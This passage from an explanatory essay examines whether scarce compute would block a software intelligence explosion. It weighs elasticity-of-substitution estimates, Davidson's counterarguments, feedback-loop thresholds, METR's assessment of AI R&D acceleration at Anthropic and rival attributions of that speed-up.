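| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

With four times the labour, the results are so similar that a company could hardly tell them apart, so it could get a real speed-up from AI without learning whether it was close to a ceiling.

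A ceiling on the pace of research would rule out an intelligence explosion in most cases, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find. The exception is if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, even with the same number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible.

Even without a ceiling, scarce compute makes an explosion less likely. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, an explosion requires r (the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles) to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. Eth and Davidson made a similar allowance in their original estimate when they cut the range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

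### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace staff with chips will buy many more chips per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. The elasticity is the slope of this response:

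ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Their first model counts compute in the ordinary way and gives a σ of 2.58. By that estimate, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, so a shortage of chips might not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second model counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and it gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two models give different answers because the largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages even as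 the price of a calculation fell.

The data are too weak to decide between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the second model's two inputs, is the same every year. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it, although the two figures may define research differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

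### Why Davidson expects a high ceiling

Tom Davidson responds to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Some critics had taken values of σ from other industries. For example, a study of American manufacturing found a σ of about 0.7, which would limit AI software progress to roughly six times its present speed.

Davidson thinks such figures are weak evidence about AI research. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its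 median one. The median guess was a factor of six.

Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. A factory may take decades to do this. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks by stopping unpromising tests early, running smaller ones, or working on improvements that need little testing.

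His best argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers double training efficiency, they can run twice as many tests at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow, even though the hardware is fixed.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. If a company has 10^27 FLOP a year for research and its largest training runs take 10^26, it can run ten full-size tests a year or 1,000 at 1% of full size, and more efficient software changes neither number. Davidson answers that the world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. The number of near-full-size tests the world could run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress has not slowed accordingly.

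This is good evidence against the claim that progress depends strictly on the number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a future in which the supply of chips is fixed, because even the smaller experiments grew over those ten years, and a leading company may have gained a bigger share of the world's chips.

Davidson also finds the implied ceilings too low. He considers it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would be limited to speeding up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts the limit is as low as thirtyfold. This is his judgment after talking to AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, scarce compute would hardly slow an intelligence explosion at first but could stop it later. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone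 would raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

### Algorithms that need large tests

Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold at larger scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the largest efficiency gains came from changes whose benefits grew with compute. Davidson illustrates the problem with invented figures for a mixture-of-experts design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. A team that could test only at the smaller scale might decide the design was not worth pursuing.

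Scale can also distort estimates of r, which rely on past growth in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company discovers the design while its training runs are small, then increases training compute a thousandfold and credits the algorithm with the whole fourfold gain. Its estimate of r will be too high for a future in which compute stays fixed.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small because companies probably measure their gains over short periods. But in his example from the previous section, holding compute constant reduces the gain from 3.3 to 2.5, about a quarter less on a logarithmic scale. Even a modest correction like this can matter because estimates of r are so close to 1. It would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold for an explosion.

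Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does not increase capability until the company gets more chips.

They also give a reason to doubt that the real world works this way. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that make good use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past progress can't show how many such algorithms exist, because the leading companies had little reason to look for them.

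### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Instead of estimating σ, Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly one improvement in AI leads to the next. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration, without more human labour or training compute, if

(return to research) × (research effort gained per point) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1

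The return to research is the same quantity as r. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so it equals 1. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last factor, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds roughly 15 points. The condition becomes

1 × (research effort gained per point) × 6.5 > 1

so each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

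A rough estimate of the real figure comes from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%.

If one extra point of capability raises algorithmic efficiency by about 9%, that improvement adds another 0.56 of a point, which then adds 0.32 of a point, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. At 15%, each point would produce roughly one more point, and the process would continue.

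The 9% estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because it relies on staff's opinions of their own productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asks what question staff were asked in the survey and how long they spent answering it. Labour is also only part of research. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold gain in labour raises overall research effort by a factor of 2.1, or about 5% per point.

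But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If half of the logarithmic gain came in the last four points, each of those points corresponds to a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

The threshold is equally uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's 2026 estimate suggests, while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and the estimate of 9% exceeds it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps organise the evidence, but its inputs are too uncertain to show whether AI companies pass the threshold.

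### Narrow gains and growth spurts

A company could pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units of compute to 55. Even if the second process needed no compute at all, the first would still need 50 units, so progress would speed up and then stall unless AI started improving the first process too.

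METR found a similar pattern in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. More AI labour therefore had diminishing returns even on a well-defined task. The costs covered both chips for experiments and compute to run the agents, so the result doesn't show which of the two limited progress.

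Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful elsewhere. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become much better at speeding up training and solving mathematical problems without becoming much better at learning an unfamiliar job. However, an AI system searching for better benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from very few examples and updating weights during deployment. Faster progress on narrow tasks would then lead to the general learning that current products lack.

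### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has accelerated research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

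Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. Even people who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

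METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible reasons for the gap. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

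Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview rather than a lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them, and the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration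 over the next year. That finding bears on the compute objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

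Capability grows through both training compute and better software. If software normally supplies 60% of the growth and the contribution from compute stays the same, software progress has to become about 2.7 times as fast to double the total:

0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2

Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 for this factor. Labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. New ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra suggests the figure might now be around 10. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models.

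Kwa reached a much lower figure in July from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their research output rose by about

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

Some of the extra code may be wordier or less useful than what people wrote before, so Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. In Greenblatt's formula, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes overall research 1.8 times as fast, and multiplying it by 3.5 makes research twice as fast.

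The difference between 2.5 in the spring and 10 or 12 in the autumn is large. AI may have improved quickly over the summer, or helped with much more than code. The staff's own estimates may also be too high. Developers in an earlier METR trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by a similar amount. Researchers also may not have needed to become ten times as productive, because they had more chips for experiments.

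### Credit for AI or for chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes experimental compute from training compute, which METR excluded as the cause of the acceleration. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas worth testing, the company has a strong reason to give them twice as many chips to test them on.

With Greenblatt's formula, doubling both inputs gives

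2^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% combines labour and compute, the share due to AI labour alone is 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

Whether research effort can make up for scarce compute makes a large difference to a software intelligence explosion. Suppose equal increases in AI labour and experimental compute raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. The same AI labour on the original chips would have raised it to only 1.7^0.55, or about 1.3 times. Most of the observed speed-up would then have depended on more hardware.

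The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that Anthropic increased its experimental compute in step with the gains from AI. Anthropic would want to do so, but chips are scarce, and if it could not buy more, it would have to take them from customers or training runs. If it added fewer chips than Tadepalli assumes, AI caused more of the acceleration. METR saw internal data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the public cannot check whether its guess accounts for experimental compute. Tadepalli has shown that the 80% figure is not evidence for what AI could do on fixed hardware, but has not established how much of the acceleration came from AI.

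Both figures could also be right, in a sense. If AI produced more good ideas and Anthropic bought chips to test them, AI indirectly caused the whole gain. The difference may not matter to a company that can buy more chips, but it matters to a government considering limits on research compute and to anyone trying to predict progress without new hardware.

### When AI researchers compete with experiments for chips

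AI researchers also need chips to run on. Suppose a company with human researchers uses all its research chips for experiments, then starts running AI researchers on some of them. Under Greenblatt's formula, the best division is 55% of the chips for AI researchers and 45% for experiments, if AI labour grows in proportion to its chips and does nearly all the research. The loss of experiments would by itself reduce progress by about 30%. To make up for that, the AI researchers would have to nearly double the company's total research labour.

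Growth in the total number of chips has so far made this choice easier. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year. In the same formula, that alone multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive, research effort grows about fivefold. Anthropic could therefore keep accelerating for some time even if labour could not easily replace compute.

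If chip growth slowed and compute grew by only 50% a year, compute's contribution to research effort would fall from a factor of 1.6 to 1.2. Research labour would have to grow by an extra 76% each year to compensate. With a σ of 0.5, extra labour could compensate only until the company neared the ceiling.

Forecasts differ in how they treat a slowdown in compute growth. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, it also slows algorithmic progress. In a model of a software intelligence explosion, AI labour can replace the missing compute.

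Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons to take a slowdown seriously. Electricity could run short, and investment in AI could reach the limit of what the economy can support. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But if AI raises companies' revenue, they can afford more chips, which creates another feedback loop. An explosion that relied on this loop would not be a software explosion, because it would need new hardware.

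### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but consider it expensive. Using AI labour instead of people would cost less. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

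A test would have to vary labour or compute by much more than a factor of two. Doubling labour at fixed compute increases progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% in Greenblatt's formula, and a survey or a small experiment could easily miss that difference. Cutting a team's compute to a tenth would make the two easier to tell apart, because the team would keep 18% of its normal pace if σ is 0.5 and 35% in Greenblatt's formula. The test would also have to last long enough for the team to change its methods, since Davidson's argument depends on researchers adapting to scarce compute.

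Ordinary trials of AI assistance no longer clearly show even how much AI speeds up a programmer, which is a simpler question. In a February update, METR (2026) said its newer data were only very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure time when developers ran several AI agents at once.

Companies could publish other useful figures without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the split of research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI labour. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research. Davidson wants companies to publish efficiency gains measured at constant compute.

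Anthropic's experimental compute for each month since early 2025 would be the most useful figure for judging the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. If that compute grew no faster than before while progress doubled, METR's explanation would look much stronger, but if it grew in step with the gains from AI, Tadepalli would probably be right. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making three measurements public, one of which is the allocation of compute. The company also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data.
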